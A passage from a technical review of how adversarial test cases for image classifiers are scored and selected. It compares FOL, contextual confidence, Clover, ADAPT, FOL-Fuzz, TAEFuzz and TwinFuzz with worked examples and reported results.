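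An exact score of zero doesn't guarantee that the loss is at its global maximum. The score is also zero at the lower maximum, which has only half the gain, and at the saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Wang, Chen and colleagues write that the loss is at its highest when the score is zero. That is certain only if the loss is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, and the loss of a neural network generally isn't. Masked gradients can also make the score misleading. If rounding turns every gradient entry into zero, both formulas give a perfect score to a seed that the attack has not moved, so testers should check that a sample fails before using either formula.

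In RobOT's experiments, models that were more robust after retraining had adversarial examples with lower FOL values, and on CIFAR-10, PGD samples had lower values than FGSM samples. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between models to the flatter loss of the more robust ones, and the length of a gradient measures flatness. These comparisons between models and between attacks do not establish that the test cases with low values within one pool are the closest to the highest loss around their seeds.

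*QuoTe*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, later generalised RobOT to cover fairness as well as robustness, with experiments on both tabular data and images. Users of either framework can check the code with the (3, 4) example, where a correct implementation returns 0 at (0.6, 0.8).

Wang, Wei and colleagues give another description of FOL, as the Euclidean distance between a test case and its seed. The seed in the (3, 4) example would then score 0, and the point with the highest loss would score 1. RobOT's definition uses the gradient, not this distance. But Wang, Wei and colleagues used RobOT's published code in their experiments, so the mistaken description may not have affected their results.

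### Selecting a spread of scores

If a low FOL marked a strong test case, a tester could simply keep the lowest values. Wang, Chen and colleagues instead propose two strategies that keep a range of them:

- The Bi-End Strategy (BE-ST) sorts the pool by FOL and takes half the suite from each end.
- The K-Multisection Strategy (KM-ST) divides the range between the lowest and highest values into k equal sections and takes the same number of test cases at random from each.

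Suppose a pool of 1,000 test cases has values from 0 to 8, and 900 of the values are below 2. For a suite of 40 with k = 4, KM-ST takes ten test cases from each of the ranges 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8. The lowest range therefore supplies a quarter of the suite, although it holds nine tenths of the pool. BE-ST takes the test cases with the 20 lowest and the 20 highest values.

The idea of mixing strong and weak test cases comes from research on adversarial training. In the RobOT plots, KM-ST selects test cases evenly across the range of losses, while BE-ST selects more cases with higher losses. The BE-ST result is surprising if a high FOL means a low loss, because half of a BE-ST suite should then have low losses. This may be because RobOT's formula can also give a high value where the loss is high, as it does at the global maximum in the table.

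In one passage, Wang, Wei and colleagues say that KM-ST samples from equal ranges of FOL, as in the RobOT paper. In another, they say that it divides the sorted pool equally into sublists. If the sublists have equal numbers of test cases, about 36 of the 40 selected in the example would have FOL values below 2, the same as under random selection. Any comparison of KM-ST with random selection therefore depends on which version the code uses.

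Neither strategy accounts for which seed a test case comes from or whether it duplicates another. When PGD alternates between two points, as in the one-coordinate example, every copy of the failing point has the same FOL, so the copies are adjacent in the sorted list and BE-ST may select them all.

Wang, Wei and colleagues object that such suites have no clear direction, because a selected test case need not have a higher loss than the rejected ones from the same seed. Developers may therefore find the selection hard to interpret. Keeping a spread of scores is still reasonable if the aim is variety in strength, but not if it is to keep the worst case for each seed.

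### Contextual confidence

Contextual confidence (CC) averages the probability of the adversarial label v over k slightly altered copies of the test case t:

$$\text{CC}(t) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_v(t+\omega_j)$$

Each ωⱼ is a small random perturbation. Wang, Wei and colleagues use 20 copies and a limit of δ = 0.01. In their invented example, two test cases score 0.57 and 0.82 but would have the same Gini score because their prediction vectors are identical. One neighbour of the lower-scoring test case has a probability of only 0.11 for the adversarial label. With only three labels, another must be more probable, so the model gives this neighbour a different label.

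Retraining a network on a test case is supposed to correct its errors on similar cases as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute this to the linearity of the activation functions, which the network applies to the output of each neuron.

The score needs no gradients, so it still works when they are masked. It would also help with classifiers such as k-winners-take-all, on which PGD often finds a failure and then moves away from it, because the neighbours show whether such a failure is isolated. The main drawback is the computation required. With 20 neighbours per test case, a pool of 50,000 FGSM and 50,000 PGD test cases requires two million forward passes, whereas the Gini score can reuse the pass that detected the failure. Twenty neighbours also give a fairly rough estimate. If their probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is about 0.07, too large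 to separate a score of 0.80 from one of 0.85 reliably.

On a smooth model, the neighbours may add little information. Take the CIFAR-10 image used to illustrate FGSM, with gradient entries of size 0.01. Random changes of up to 0.01 per value typically shift its loss by about 0.003, while a sign step of the same size shifts it by about 0.3. The random neighbours therefore receive almost the same probabilities as the test case, even if a much more damaging or harmless sample lies just as close, so contextual confidence nearly equals the model's ordinary confidence in the wrong label. With two labels, ranking by contextual confidence then puts the failing test cases with the highest loss first, the reverse of the Gini order.

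Real networks are less regular than this calculation assumes. Wang, Wei and colleagues divided pools of FGSM and PGD test cases into five groups by score, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1, and drew suites of up to 6,000 cases from each group, so the scores in these pools vary a good deal. Some of that variation may come from the network's confidence on the test cases themselves. Ranking the same pool by ordinary confidence would show how much the neighbours add.

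The reasoning behind the score also requires the neighbourhood radius δ to be much smaller than the perturbation size ε. Clover's own test cases roughly meet this condition, with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05 on the ordinary models. But the FGSM test cases in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pools moved each value by only 0.01, so δ was as large as the perturbation and the correctly classified seed lay at the edge of the neighbourhood. Random copies rarely land near the seed in so many dimensions, but they were no longer close to the test case relative to the size of the perturbation.

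### Selection in layers

Ranking all test cases by contextual confidence alone could fill the suite with test cases from a few seeds. Wang, Wei and colleagues prevent this by selecting in layers. The first layer contains each seed's highest-scoring test case, the second contains each seed's next highest, and so on. They add whole layers to the suite until one no longer fits, then fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring test cases from that layer.

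Suppose three seeds have test cases with these scores:

| Seed | Top test case | Runner-up | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Left arrow | 0.70 | 0.40 | – |
| Faded sign | 0.30 | – | – |

With layering, a suite of four contains the top test case from each of the three seeds, plus the stop sign's second-highest-scoring case, at 0.94. A plain ranking would select all three stop-sign cases and one left-arrow case, leaving out the faded sign. Layering includes the faded sign's case, despite its score of 0.30, to cover another seed.

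If the pool has more seeds than the suite has places, even the first layer is too large for the suite. This was probably the case when Wang, Wei and colleagues selected suites of 1,000 to 20,000 test cases from their FGSM and PGD pools. If each attack made one test case per seed, the first layer held tens of thousands. The rule then kept the better of the two test cases for each seed and dropped the seeds whose best scores were lowest. It therefore selected mostly between seeds, although the criticism of PGD is about selecting between samples from the same seed.

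Dropping seeds by score may also change the mix of subjects. If the model's mistakes on stop signs are more stable than those on arrows, more of the remaining seeds will be stop signs. The rule doesn't balance the seeds by correct label or by adversarial label.

KM-ST and BE-ST have no similar rule for seeds, so comparing them with the full Clover selection changes both the score and the treatment of seeds. Applying the same layers to all the scores would separate the two effects.

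### Agreement and representativeness

Contextual confidence approximates a relation between suite and pool that requires a kept test case and its omitted neighbours to have similar probabilities. The score measures how high the neighbours' probabilities are for one label, which is slightly different.

If the adversarial label has probability 0.55 for a test case and for all its neighbours, the test case represents their outputs perfectly and scores 0.55. If the label has probability 0.99 for another test case and 1.00, 0.95 and 0.51 for its neighbours, that test case resembles its neighbours less but scores 0.82 and ranks higher. A score closer to the stated relation would measure the average difference between the prediction vector of the test case and those of its neighbours.

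The neighbours are also random copies, while the relation is between test cases in the pool. A test case may agree with all its random neighbours and still represent no other test case in the pool, because none lies within δ. This is likely for PGD runs from different starting points, since Mądry and colleagues found that such runs end at widely scattered points. Successive samples on a single path are usually much closer together, so the relation is more useful for removing near-copies from a path than for summarising many separate runs.

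A higher score is stronger evidence that the test case lies deep inside a region where the model gives the same wrong label. Deep failures are useful to find because they survive small disturbances and because random noise is more likely to hit a wide region than a narrow one. If every failing point matters equally, a sample from a wide region also represents more of them.

But preferring samples deep inside a failing range can leave other kinds of failure out. In the one-coordinate example, the model errs when the change d is between 0.035 and 0.065. Suppose it also gives a different wrong label between 0.090 and 0.094. In the middle of the wide range, all of a point's neighbours within 0.005 also fail. Even at the centre of the narrow range, only 40% of the neighbours within that distance share the point's wrong label. Ranking by agreement therefore puts samples from the narrow range below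 many similar samples from the wide range, even though only the narrow range shows the second wrong label.

Layering by seed doesn't solve this, because both failures come from one seed. Wang, Wei and colleagues count distinct pairs of seed and adversarial label when they evaluate a finished suite, but their selection rule groups test cases only by seed. Grouping by those pairs instead would put the best sample of each wrong label into the first layer. This would require no further model runs, because the tester already knows the adversarial label of every failing test case.

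## Test generators that select while they perturb

The Gini score, FOL and contextual confidence can rank a pool of samples after it has been generated. A generator can also apply such a measure during generation and use its remaining steps on the samples that score well. Software engineers call this guided fuzzing, where fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically altered inputs. ADAPT, RobOT and Clover are guided fuzzers, but they use different measures and apply them at different points in the search.

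### ADAPT

*Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) presents ADAPT, which looks for inputs that activate neurons no earlier input activated. The team developed it because older tools use a fixed rule to choose which neurons to activate, and no fixed rule worked well on every network. DLFuzz, for example, did worse than a random approach on the image classifier ResNet-50 under one measure of coverage.

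The tester supplies a model, a seed, a limit on the distance from the seed and a coverage measure. The simplest measure counts a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a threshold. ADAPT keeps a record of the covered neurons and a list of samples to perturb, which at first contains only the seed. It then works as follows:

1. Take a sample from the list and choose ten neurons.
2. Move the sample along the gradient of those neurons' summed outputs, which raises them.
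3. Run the model on the result. If it covers a new neuron and is close enough to the seed, add it to the list and update the record.
4. After three moves, return to line 1.

Unlike PGD, ADAPT checks every intermediate sample. The check does not use the loss or the label, so a sample can pass it even if the model classifies that sample correctly. The tester has to pick out the misclassified samples separately. If a sample does not pass the check, ADAPT leaves it out of the list but still starts the next perturbation from it.

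Which samples ADAPT keeps also depends on the order of its search. If two samples both activate neuron 4 and no other new neuron, ADAPT keeps whichever it reaches first, even if the other has a much higher loss. Wang, Wei and colleagues also object that ADAPT does not measure the test cases it keeps from one seed against a common baseline, so it is unclear which are more representative. Coverage itself may be a poor guide, since Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) that higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects.

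ADAPT learns which neurons to choose. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron is in the first quarter of the layers, has weights in the top 10% or has never been active. A strategy gives each feature a weight, scores each neuron by adding up the weights of the features it has, and picks the ten neurons with the highest scores. ADAPT starts with random strategies and records what each one covers. It keeps a small set that together covers the most, then mixes pairs of them and adds random noise to make new strategies. Lee and colleagues compared ADAPT with five other techniques on four networks. On average, it was three times as effective at increasing coverage and six times as effective at finding various adversarial inputs.

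### FOL-Fuzz

RobOT's generator, FOL-Fuzz, moves samples along the gradient of an objective that combines the model's output probabilities with FOL:

$$\sum_{i=2}^{k} P(c_i) - P(c_1) + \lambda\,\text{FOL}(x')$$

Here x′ is the current sample, c₁ is the label of the sample the search started from, and c₂ to c_k are the labels with the next-highest probabilities. Wang, Chen and colleagues set k to 5 and λ to 1. The probability terms shift the prediction towards four rival labels, and the last term raises FOL. The search runs as follows:

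1. Take a sample from the seed's list, which at first contains only the seed.
2. Move it along the gradient of the objective. A random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 scales the move, to avoid duplicates.
3. Accept the result if it is within ε and its FOL either equals or exceeds the highest value so far, or is below 10⁻¹⁸.
4. Return accepted samples to the list. If the label has changed, also put them in the test pool.
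5. After three moves, take the next sample from the list.

The two acceptance tests match RobOT's Bi-End Strategy for selection. Wang, Wei and colleagues write that RobOT outputs every failing intermediate sample, but in the published algorithm a failing sample must also pass one of these tests.

Both tests can reject useful failures. In the one-coordinate example, where the loss peaks in the middle of the failing range, RobOT's formula gives an FOL of 4 at the seed, less than 1.2 throughout that range and 0 at the peak. If the record of the highest FOL starts at the seed's value, the rising-FOL test rejects every failing sample, and the near-zero test accepts only the exact peak. The rising-FOL test does better when the worst case is in a corner of the allowed region. On the PGD path of the two-coordinate example, FOL falls at the first step and then reaches a new high at each later step,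 so the test accepts all the later samples, including the global maximum.

If the loss is cross-entropy, failing samples are also unlikely to pass the near-zero test. The gradient almost vanishes when the model is confidently right, but when the model is confidently wrong, the gradient is roughly the difference between the gradients of two scores, which is rarely near zero. The test may therefore mostly accept samples that the model still classifies correctly.

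RobOT's published listing does not give a starting value for the highest FOL recorded or specify whether that record resets for each seed. It also measures distance from the sample taken off the list, which may already be perturbed, so several short moves could end more than ε from the original seed. Anyone who uses RobOT should check how the code handles the FOL record and the distance limit.

FOL-Fuzz finds far fewer failures on adversarially trained models. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute this to the rule that ends each search after three moves or once FOL has almost stopped changing. If FOL settles quickly, the search can end before the label changes, so the seed yields no failure. If FOL settles slowly, the list fills with intermediate samples, and FOL-Fuzz processes all of them before reaching the next original seed. They did not test either explanation separately. The first is consistent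 with the lower FOL values that RobOT's designers measured on more robust models.

The drop shows in the number of test cases. Clover generated 3.6 times as many as RobOT on ordinary models and 9.2 times as many on adversarially trained ones, while its ratio to ADAPT fell from 2.5 to 2.1. ADAPT therefore appears to have made about 1.4 times as many test cases as RobOT on ordinary models and more than four times as many on adversarially trained ones. So the stall is specific to FOL-Fuzz and does not affect every guided fuzzer to the same degree.

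### Clover

Clover reuses successful perturbations. For each seed, it stores the difference between the seed and its best failing test case, meaning the one with the highest contextual confidence. Wang, Wei and colleagues call this difference an adversarial front object. Clover then groups the seeds by true label and adversarial label, because a change that worked on one seed may also help with a similar one. For example, all stop signs whose best test case is classified as "speed limit" form one group.

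The inputs are a model, a set of seeds, the average number of attempts per seed and the size of the final suite. Clover begins with one gradient step from each seed, much as FGSM does, and stores the perturbation if the result fails. After that, it visits the seeds in turn. Each attempt on a seed has five stages:

1. Take the stored perturbation of another seed in the same group.
2. Add it to the seed, together with the seed's own stored perturbation and its gradient, and clip the result to the allowed region.
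3. Take five gradient steps from there.
4. Run the model on the end point, and discard it if the model classifies it correctly.
5. Otherwise put it in the pool and compute its contextual confidence. If this beats the seed's record, store the new difference from the seed.

Suppose an image has two coordinates and ε is 0.05. The seed's own stored perturbation is (0.04, −0.02), the other seed's is (0.03, 0.03), and the gradient contributes (0.01, 0.01). The sum is (0.08, 0.02), which clipping reduces to (0.05, 0.02), and the five steps start there. If the seed's record is 0.70, a visit with four attempts might go like this:

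| Attempt | Label at the end point | Contextual confidence | Added to the pool | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 0.78 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.74 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 3 | Correct | – | No | 0.78 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.85 | Yes | 0.85 |

The last three attempts all build on the perturbation from the first. The weaker failure from the second attempt still goes into the pool, but it enters the test suite only if it later passes the layered selection described above.

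Seeds that have improved more often get more attempts. If the average is five attempts per visit, a seed with twice the average number of successes gets ten and one with half the average gets three, provided the group contains enough other seeds. This concentrates the search on seeds that have already produced failures, though the layers later correct some of that imbalance.

#### The inner loop

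The five gradient steps amount to a short PGD run. Their lengths follow half a sine wave. With gradient entries of size 1, they are 10%, 17%, 20%, 17% and 10% of ε. Wang, Wei and colleagues chose this schedule because research on training suggests that uniform steps can miss some regions. The number of steps is ε divided by the neighbourhood radius δ, rounded up. They halved ε to 0.025 for the adversarially trained models, which by this formula gives only three steps.

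Clover computes a gradient at each sample in this run but checks the label and the contextual confidence only at the end point, so it does not compare samples within the run. If the run enters a failing range at the third step and leaves it by the fifth, Clover misses the failure, as in the silent successes that Pintor and colleagues counted. Wang, Wei and colleagues criticised PGD for the same omission.

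Clover selects among completed attempts, much like PGD with several restarts and a rule that keeps the best end point. But Clover borrows its starting points from other seeds and scores the end points by contextual confidence, while PGD with restarts usually uses the loss. Each end point that beats the previous best feeds into Clover's next attempt, but that attempt also adds another seed's perturbation, which moves the search to a new place. Clover therefore does not continue the old path, although its reuse of end points could be seen as choosing between successive versions of a test case.

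Good results for Clover would therefore be weak evidence that selecting among PGD's intermediate samples helps. A direct test would also score the failing samples from each of the first four steps. The gradient computations already provide their labels, and scoring all four samples, with 20 neighbours each, would take at most 80 more forward passes per attempt.

### Cost per kept sample

Checks during generation take computing time that plain PGD could spend on more seeds. The work for a single search compares as follows:

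| Method | Gradient steps | Other work | What can enter the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 10 | One run to check the last label | The last sample, or every failing one |
| ADAPT | 3 | One coverage check per step | Failing samples with new coverage |
| FOL-Fuzz | 3 | FOL at every new sample | Failing samples that pass an FOL test |
| Clover | 5 | One label check, then 20 neighbours if it fails | The failing end point |

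If forward and backward passes count equally, ten-step PGD needs 21 passes per seed. A Clover attempt needs 31 if its end point fails and 11 otherwise, ignoring the seed's gradient, which several attempts share. If both methods succeed half the time, each kept sample takes 42 passes with either method. At lower success rates, Clover needs fewer passes per kept sample because it computes the neighbours only for failures. Forward passes also take less time than backward ones, which slightly favours Clover.

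PGD needs far fewer passes per failing sample if the tester keeps every failing sample on its path. A run that fails from the sixth step onwards yields five failing samples in the same 21 passes, or about four passes each, though the samples may be near-copies of one another.

Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the main computation in FOL-Fuzz as one gradient per step, which is probably an underestimate. FOL is the length of a gradient, so moving a sample in the direction that raises FOL requires differentiating that gradient, which takes at least one more backward pass.

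Wang, Chen and colleagues timed FOL-Fuzz against ADAPT on the same datasets. In twenty minutes on CIFAR-10, FOL-Fuzz produced 4,050 test cases (one every 0.30 seconds) and ADAPT produced 6,947 (one every 0.17 seconds). Averaged over four datasets, FOL-Fuzz produced 13,667 and ADAPT 17,864. But ADAPT could spend up to 20 seconds on each CIFAR-10 seed. If it always used the full 20 seconds, its test cases came from only 60 seeds, with about 116 from each. The researchers also noticed that ADAPT makes many test cases around one seed. Retraining on the smaller FOL-Fuzz pools improved robust accuracy more than retraining on ADAPT's.

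The same time limits affect the comparison with Clover. In the longest runs, each tool had 18,000 seconds for 18,000 seeds. ADAPT could spend up to 10 seconds on each seed, so it could reach as few as 1,800 of them. On CIFAR-100 the limit was 20 seconds, which lowers that figure to 900. Part of Clover's advantage may come from spreading its time over more seeds, and running ADAPT with a shorter limit per seed would show how much.

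### TAEFuzz

Later generators changed the direction of the steps and the choice of starting points. In *TAEFuzz*, Ji, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate test cases on a surrogate, a different model with similar decision boundaries, then run them on the target. This imitates an attacker who cannot access the target's gradients. It also means the search cannot use the target's response to decide which sample to perturb next.

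Samples made on one model often depend on its peculiarities and fail to fool another. Earlier methods reduce this problem by adding momentum to PGD's steps, or by using the gradients of random neighbours to adjust the steps' direction. Ji and colleagues found that neighbours drawn from within a fixed radius, the usual choice, gave nearly identical maps of the image regions that influence the prediction. They argue that this lets the search get stuck at a local maximum. TAEFuzz draws its neighbours from several radii to make them more varied.

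Clover runs the model on the neighbours of a finished test case to judge it, whereas TAEFuzz uses neighbours during the search to choose the next step. The neighbours add computation. For example, a method that takes the gradient at the current sample and at 20 neighbours needs 210 gradients for ten steps, compared with 10 for plain PGD.

TAEFuzz also limits each pixel's change according to the surrounding pixels, because changes in smooth areas such as a clear sky are easy to see. If the target turns out to be fragile, a separate module, trained partly on the test cases, removes perturbations from the target's inputs. None of these components ranks or filters the samples on a path.

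With one surrogate, the new neighbour scheme raised the success rate of untargeted attacks by between 17.7% and 37.1%. For targeted attacks, the increase over the best earlier methods was between 56.2% and 71.2%. The denoising module made the target models 10% more robust on average than existing defences did. These results concern failures that transfer between models, which may represent a weakness that several models share. They are not evidence that a test case represents its close neighbours.

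### TwinFuzz

*TWINFUZZ* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) selects inputs before perturbing them. It starts with adversarial examples from a standard attack and runs each one through both the adversarially trained model under test and a more vulnerable model. It keeps an example only if both models give it the same label. It then discards examples that look too different from the original image, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that compares brightness, contrast and structure.

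The remaining examples become starting points. Each has a fixed number of mutations, and TwinFuzz moves it along the gradient of

$$\lambda\,\text{FOL}(x) + \beta H(x) + L(x)$$

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction and L is the cross-entropy loss. Dai and colleagues derive the last two terms from information theory and intend them to expose failures that carry over to other attacks. The FOL term is RobOT's formula, with the error described earlier. TwinFuzz searches for high values of it, although RobOT's designers read a low value as the sign of a strong test case.

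Agreement between the robust and vulnerable models is weaker evidence than Dai and colleagues suggest that an example lies near the robust model's decision boundary. Both models may be right, or both may be confidently wrong. Dai and colleagues reason that an adversarial example usually fools the vulnerable model, so if the robust model agrees, the example is probably near that boundary. Checking for agreement requires no correct labels, so it is useful for unlabelled data. For test cases made from labelled seeds, the tester can check whether both models fail.

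The objective may not keep the search near the boundary either. With two labels and FOL left out, the entropy and the loss are both 0.69 when the correct label has a probability of 0.5. At a probability of 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.06 but the loss rises to 4.61. Unless β is above about 6, the objective is higher for the confident failure, so the search would tend towards the worst case near the seed.

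Dai and colleagues retrained 11 combinations of model and dataset on test cases from each generator, using a tenth as many test cases as training examples. All the models had already undergone adversarial training. The table gives average robust accuracy against DeepFool, the basic iterative method (BIM) and a version of BIM with momentum (MIM), when the same attack supplied the starting examples:

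| Test cases used for retraining | DeepFool | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| ADAPT | 34.8% | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| RobOT | 46.9% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| TwinFuzz | 65.8% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| TwinFuzz without the agreement rule | 46.9% | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| TwinFuzz without the similarity filter | 46.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| TwinFuzz without the entropy and loss terms | 49.2% | 51.4% | 51.7% |

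Removing any one component brings TwinFuzz down to roughly RobOT's level. This supports the view that selection matters, since two of the three components are filters. However, removing one of three separate improvements would normally leave part of the advantage over RobOT, so the components may only work in combination.

The advantage persisted when the attack changed. After retraining on test cases that started from BIM examples, the models reached 53.6% against DeepFool, compared with 36.2% for RobOT. With the two attacks swapped, the figures were 60.7% and 47.7%. Gains were much smaller on PACS, which tests models on a picture style absent from their training data. Robust accuracy there rose by at most 3.7 points over the adversarially trained model and never exceeded 46%.

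The experiments did not include AutoAttack, so stronger attacks might lower these figures considerably. They also did not include a model retrained on the same number of unfiltered attack examples, so a tester cannot tell how much TwinFuzz gains over continuing adversarial training with BIM, which would take less work per test case.

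## Failures that gradient-sign suites leave out

A gradient-sign suite can include the worst case around every seed and still miss whole kinds of failure. It can also consist of inputs that the model will rarely receive in use. Scores for single test cases reveal neither problem, so testers have to compare the suite with other suites or with the inputs they expect in operation.

### Tests from other generators

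Models retrained on FGSM and PGD samples in the RobOT experiments did worse on tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT, but the average drops hide large differences between datasets. The retrained models classified the following shares of the new tests correctly:

| Dataset | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.14% | 72.24% | 76.21% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 44.56% | 33.58% | 43.32% |
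| SVHN | 34.55% | 31.00% | 24.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.44% | 13.93% | 17.64% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues do not report the original models' scores on these tests. If the tools made the tests against the original models and kept only failures, those models would score 0%. In that case, retraining on attack samples also repaired about three quarters of the other tools' failures on MNIST, but fewer than one in five on CIFAR-10.

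Part of the gap depends on which attack samples the tester keeps. The experiment applied three selection rules to the same FGSM and PGD samples. Averaged over the three tools and four datasets, models retrained on suites selected by Bi-End classified 45.6% of the new tests correctly, compared with 43.0% for K-Multisection and 34.1% for DeepGini.

Retraining on ADAPT's test cases raised accuracy on FGSM and PGD samples by an average of 53.39%, compared with 48.36% for DeepXplore's and 31.18% for DLFuzz's. Suites generated by attacks often did better than all three on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, but they had an advantage because the same attacks produced the test set.

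In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared FGSM and PGD with DeepHunter, a tool that alters images at random, guided by neuron coverage. Across four datasets and nine models, the gradient methods found more failures, but retraining on samples from either approach did not repair the failures found by the other.

Yan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an earlier study and attributed it to rotation and blurring, which DeepHunter can apply and gradient attacks cannot. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting DeepHunter to differentiable changes, such as slight changes to pixel values. Retraining on gradient-made samples did not fix the failures this version found either, so rotation and blurring cannot be the whole explanation.

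Those failures may lie outside PGD's search region, because a differentiable change can still be larger than PGD's budget. PGD's stopping rule may matter too. Yang and colleagues describe PGD as running until it finds an adversarial example or runs out of time. Samples made this way tend to lie near the edge of a failing range, and samples from complete runs might have repaired more.

### Counting labels and seeds

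Wang, Wei and colleagues measure the variety of a suite by counting both the seeds that have at least one failing test case and the distinct pairs of a seed and an adversarial label. If a stop sign has three failing versions, two classified as "yield" and one as "speed limit", it adds one to the seed count and two to the pair count.

Their main comparison covers ADAPT, RobOT and Clover, and leaves out PGD. For suites of 1,000 to 6,000 test cases made on ordinary models, the averages were as follows:

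| Generator | Seeds with a failure | Pairs of seed and label |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 941 | 1,603 |
| RobOT | 1,931 | 2,101 |
| Clover | 3,250 | 3,250 |

Clover's result equals the average suite size, which is the highest possible score. This follows from the layered selection, because each of Clover's pools contained failures from more than 13,000 seeds, enough to fill even the largest suite with one test case per seed. Wang, Wei and colleagues selected the ADAPT and RobOT suites with K-Multisection, which ignores seeds, so the table compares selection rules as much as generators.

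The counts for FGSM and PGD appear separately, in the description of the pools used for the selection experiments. Even the smallest of those pools has failures for 33,944 seeds. Clover's selection rule would therefore have given a gradient-sign suite of up to 6,000 test cases the same perfect score.

Counts for whole pools are more informative about the generators. These are averages over the same four models:

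| Pool | Seeds with a failure | Pairs of seed and label | Labels per seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1,314 | 5,664 | 4.3 |
| RobOT | 5,773 | 8,118 | 1.4 |
| Clover | 16,049 | 23,265 | 1.4 |
| FGSM and PGD | 46,845 | 53,850 | 1.1 |

The seed counts are not comparable across all rows, because FGSM and PGD ran on the whole training set, the three fuzzers were limited to 18,000 seconds, and the perturbation sizes differed. The last column suggests that the gradient-sign pools lack failures with different wrong labels for the same seed. They contain failures around a great many seeds, but usually only one wrong label for each.

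Gradient-sign suites find few distinct wrong labels per seed partly because the tester keeps few samples. If FGSM and PGD each contribute one sample per seed, no seed can have more than two wrong labels. ADAPT made about 128 test cases for each failing SVHN seed and reached an average of seven of the nine possible wrong labels. Keeping PGD's intermediate samples, or the end points of several restarts, would raise the limit for gradient-sign suites too, but the counts do not show how many labels this would add.

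A large pair count can also overstate variety, because the same confusion counts again for every seed. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, each of which can be mistaken for nine others, so Clover's 27,407 pairs repeat at most 90 different confusions. Reporting how many of the 90 occur, and how evenly, would measure coverage of failures better.

Higher counts also did not guarantee better retraining. Wang, Wei and colleagues built one version of Clover that uses the Gini score and another that uses RobOT's FOL. The Gini version's suites averaged more pairs (2,630 versus 2,069) and more seeds (2,450 versus 1,955) than the FOL version's, but retraining on them raised robust accuracy less (32.12% versus 45.84%). The test set consisted of FGSM and PGD samples, so it did not measure resistance to other kinds of failure.

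The fuzzers had more difficulty with adversarially trained models. Given 10,000 seeds, Clover found failures for an average of 4,785, ADAPT for 826 and RobOT for 293. On one published CIFAR-10 model, ADAPT and RobOT found none, even after 24 hours and with twice the usual perturbation limit. For the best adversarially trained models, Wang, Wei and colleagues cite an accuracy of 82.88% on the original images and 50.60% on PGD samples. The settings may differ, but PGD apparently finds many failures where two fuzzers designed to select more carefully found none.

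### Neuron coverage as a guide to variety

Since DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT, which all aim for neuron coverage, find failures that attack suites lack, adding coverage to PGD might seem an easy way to fill the gap. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried this with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack. They added a penalty to the attack's objective:

$$\lambda \sum_l \mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

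Here out_l stands for the outputs of the neurons in layer l, and U is a uniform distribution. The divergence is zero when all neurons in a layer are equally active. For a layer of four neurons, it is about 0.45 if one neuron has 70% of the activity and the others 10% each, and 1.39 if one neuron has all of it. Reducing the penalty spreads activity over more neurons, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the attack's usual objective.

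They generated 2,095 suites from sets of 100 images, with every label equally common in each set. The models were six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. For PGD, the budget was between 0.1 and 0.3 per pixel. Across all settings, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images without the penalty, on 53% with λ = 1 and on 35% with λ = 100,000.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured how coverage correlates with three properties of a suite, making 64 comparisons for each property. They counted correlations of 0.7 or higher as strong.

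| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fail | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Evenness of the predicted labels | 3 | 21 |

The evidence that coverage reduces the number of failures is weaker than the abstract suggests. For PGD, the correlations averaged over the eight models lie between −0.08 and 0.10, depending on the threshold at which a neuron counts as active. Coverage is therefore a very poor predictor of how often PGD succeeds. The drop from 65% to 35% may reflect competition between two aims, which almost any added term could cause. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless.

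Evenness of the predicted labels is the property closest to coverage of failures. It was measured with Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use to describe how equally a habitat's animals are divided among species. The score is the entropy of the predicted labels divided by the highest possible entropy. With ten labels, it is 1 if the model predicts all ten equally often, about 0.30 if it divides its predictions equally between two, and 0 if it always predicts the same one.

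Higher neuron coverage often made the predictions less evenly spread across labels. Some labels activate more neurons than others by default, so a search for more active neurons pushes images towards those labels. A suite can therefore activate more of the network's neurons while revealing fewer kinds of mistake.

A tester can also make the same suite appear to activate most neurons or almost none by changing the activation threshold. At a threshold of 0, the unperturbed images already activated 85.6% of neurons on average, which leaves little room for improvement. At 0.75, they activated 1.2%.

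Yang and colleagues divided DeepHunter's test cases into those that increased coverage and those that did not, then retrained models on each group. The two sets of models did not differ significantly in quality, and quality did not improve steadily as the coverage of the retraining data rose. The study repeats the work of Yan and colleagues, so its evidence against using coverage as a guide is separate from that of Harel-Canada and colleagues.

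Coverage-guided tools can usefully supplement PGD, since they find failures that retraining on PGD samples does not repair. But their value may come from changing images differently from PGD. The coverage score does not identify which of their test cases are worth keeping.

### Choosing the wrong label in advance

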